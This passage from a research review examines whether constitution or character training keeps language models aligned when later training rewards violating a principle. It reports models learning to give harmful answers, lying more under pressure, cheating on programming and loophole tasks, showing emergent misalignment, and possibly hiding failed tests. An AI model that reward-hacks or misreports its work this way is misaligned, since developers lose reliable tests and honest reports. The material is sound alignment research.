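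Kutasov and colleagues concluded from training Claude that reasons matter more than demonstrated actions, so we might expect a model to abandon a rule less easily if it knows the reason for it. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with three versions of their constitution that contained the same rules. One gave no reasons for the rules, another said the model must follow them because its constitution assigns them, and the third derived all the other rules from loyalty to America. Under the third version, for example, the model should refuse to help with serious harm because other countries won't adopt American AI unless they trust it.

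The models learned these reasons. When asked to explain their choices, those with assigned rules cited the constitution, and those with the patriotic version cited benefits to America. But all three kinds of model became about equally harmful under opposing training, and they argued their rules away about equally often and in similar ways.

This is only weak evidence that reasons don't help. Each constitution went through character training once, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between them. Concern for American exports is also an odd reason for not helping someone commit a violent crime. A model that had learned to refuse because of the harm to victims might have kept refusing for longer, but nobody has yet tested that under a similar reward. In Li and colleagues' experiments, explaining the values behind the rules did make models less likely to reinterpret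 them, though no later training rewarded those models for reinterpreting the rules.

### What survived

Later training that opposed the principle did much less damage to conduct it didn't reward. After learning to give harmful answers, the original model lied more on MASK, a test of lying under pressure, but the character-trained models lied barely more than before. The preference for American cheeses also mostly survived.

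In a second experiment with similar results, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested them on tasks that nobody can complete honestly because the checks contradict the instructions. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of these tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. But on short written tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note scored on how often it uses words like "grateful", the character-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original.

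The training also affected some behaviour it did not reward. The preference for America often weakened, and models that had learned to give harmful answers also did more harm when acting as autonomous agents. Still, a principle can apparently fail where breaking it is rewarded and continue to guide the model elsewhere. This is a problem for developers, because an assistant might do well on tests of honesty in ordinary conversation while misreporting its own test results at work.

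### Beliefs that pass every test

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a belief that passed several checks for deep belief but didn't do what a real belief should. They adapted the checks from a demanding set that Anthropic proposed for beliefs that researchers implant in a model. Under Anthropic's proposal, a deep belief should affect the model's reasoning on related subjects, hold up when an opponent argues against it, and look like genuine knowledge in the model's internal activity. The finding bears on a possible objection that the Charter models never really believed in the Charter, and that a developer who checked their beliefs more thoroughly would have noticed.

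Jose and Stastny's experiment depends on emergent misalignment, in which models that learn to cheat on programming tasks can start to misbehave in other ways, such as deceiving users or cooperating with criminals. Developers can prevent the wider misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, though the model still learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that this kind of cheating is compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix faults in their tests.

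The model seemed convinced. It described such cheating favourably in answers to direct questions and in related tasks, and it kept to this view in debate. It even approved of the kind of cheating it would later learn. If it really thought the cheating was harmless, learning it should have given the model no reason to misbehave elsewhere.

Models trained on the documents misbehaved more than models that hadn't read them. On a combined score where higher means worse conduct, the four runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that received the simple instruction during training scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. So the idea had the intended effect when it was given to the model during training, but made conduct worse when the model had apparently come to believe it beforehand.

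Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to overcome an association between cheating and bad AI systems that the model had presumably learned in pretraining. In a further experiment, they trained the model on documents linking this kind of cheating with a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. When that model learned to cheat, it did judge actions that way more often. Documents may therefore be able to create a new association but only cover up an existing one.

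The result adds another way for the possession premise to fail. A model can state a belief, defend it and apply it to related questions, yet learn from later experience as if it didn't hold that belief. Asking the assistant harder questions in March about honesty might not reveal how it will respond to training in April.

### Why opposing training does more damage

A simple piece of mathematics explains much of the pattern. Suppose that in a certain kind of situation the assistant breaks the principle with probability p, and that training gives it a reward of B for breaking the principle and K for keeping it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, one step changes the logarithm of the odds that it breaks the principle by an average of

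ηp(1 − p)(B − K),

where η is a constant that sets the size of the steps. If training is supportive, K is larger than B, the change is negative, and the assistant becomes more reliable. If training is neutral, B equals K and nothing changes on average. Under opposing training, B is larger than K and every step makes a violation more likely. How sincerely the assistant endorses the principle doesn't appear in the formula, except through its effect on p.

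The formula also suggests why character training delays the damage without preventing it. At the start, the character-trained models gave harmful answers at most 1.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.1 per cent for the original model. Training therefore had fewer violations to reward, and p(1 − p) was less than a fifth as large. But each rewarded violation makes further ones more likely, so the learning speeds up. Only a model that practically never broke the principle would be safe for long. Khursheed and colleagues used a more complicated algorithm, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not its exact speed.

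This helps reconcile the results with more encouraging ones. The effects of training on Anthropic's constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning supported them by rewarding harmlessness. Other researchers found that training against scheming lost only a little of its effect when later training taught unrelated abilities.

Neutral training isn't always harmless. The formula treats each situation separately, but one network produces the model's behaviour in all of them, so training in one situation can change behaviour in others. When Khursheed and colleagues trained a model to fix ordinary software bugs, without deliberately giving it opportunities to cheat, it too began to lie more on MASK. Baines and colleagues used documents to teach GLM-4.5-Air the rules of a fictional programming language. The model at first followed four of the rules about 75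 per cent of the time, but this fell to about 50 per cent after training on 1,024 example programs that used only other rules. De la Fuente and Conmy found that midtraining may slow such losses, but they ran their comparison only once.

A developer could also repeat the original lessons during the later training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested this on very small networks that had learned from people to avoid certain acts. When the environment started to reward only finishing the task, networks without repetition went from breaking the rules less than 1 per cent of the time to breaking them almost always. One version that kept replaying its earlier lessons broke them at most 0.01 per cent of the time.

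Repetition worked much less well for Khursheed and colleagues. In their programming experiment, about a quarter of the training still rewarded answers for following the constitution, including answers to questions about not gaming a metric, but this didn't reduce cheating on the impossible tasks. The most likely reason is that this part of the training used conversations, while the cheating happened in programming. To keep the assistant honest about failed tests, a developer would probably need to reward it for reporting them in the same kind of work where hiding them earns a reward.

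### Would a large developer's model hold out longer?

All these experiments used open models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most compared only one or a few training runs per condition. The tasks were also artificial. For example, a dispatcher who has to name a crew in a single line has little chance to act on a principle in any depth. Khursheed and colleagues made their opposing training unusually strong, since half the requests came in the disguise and every programming task allowed cheating. They used Claude models to judge most of the results, although other judges largely agreed.

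Baines and colleagues expect large developers, which have more data, more computing power and unpublished methods, to have more effective techniques than theirs. OpenAI's training for beneficial traits suggests they may be right, because it left a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than a comparison model given the same amount of training. But using about five times as many documents hardly helped the Charter model against opposing examples, so quantity alone may not be enough.

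Commercial training is also less likely to oppose a principle as blatantly as these experiments did. But the Charter model needed only 164 bad examples, and a developer could easily miss that many among thousands of approved reports. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such rewards may have contributed to the security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused, but testing this guess would require the companies' training records.
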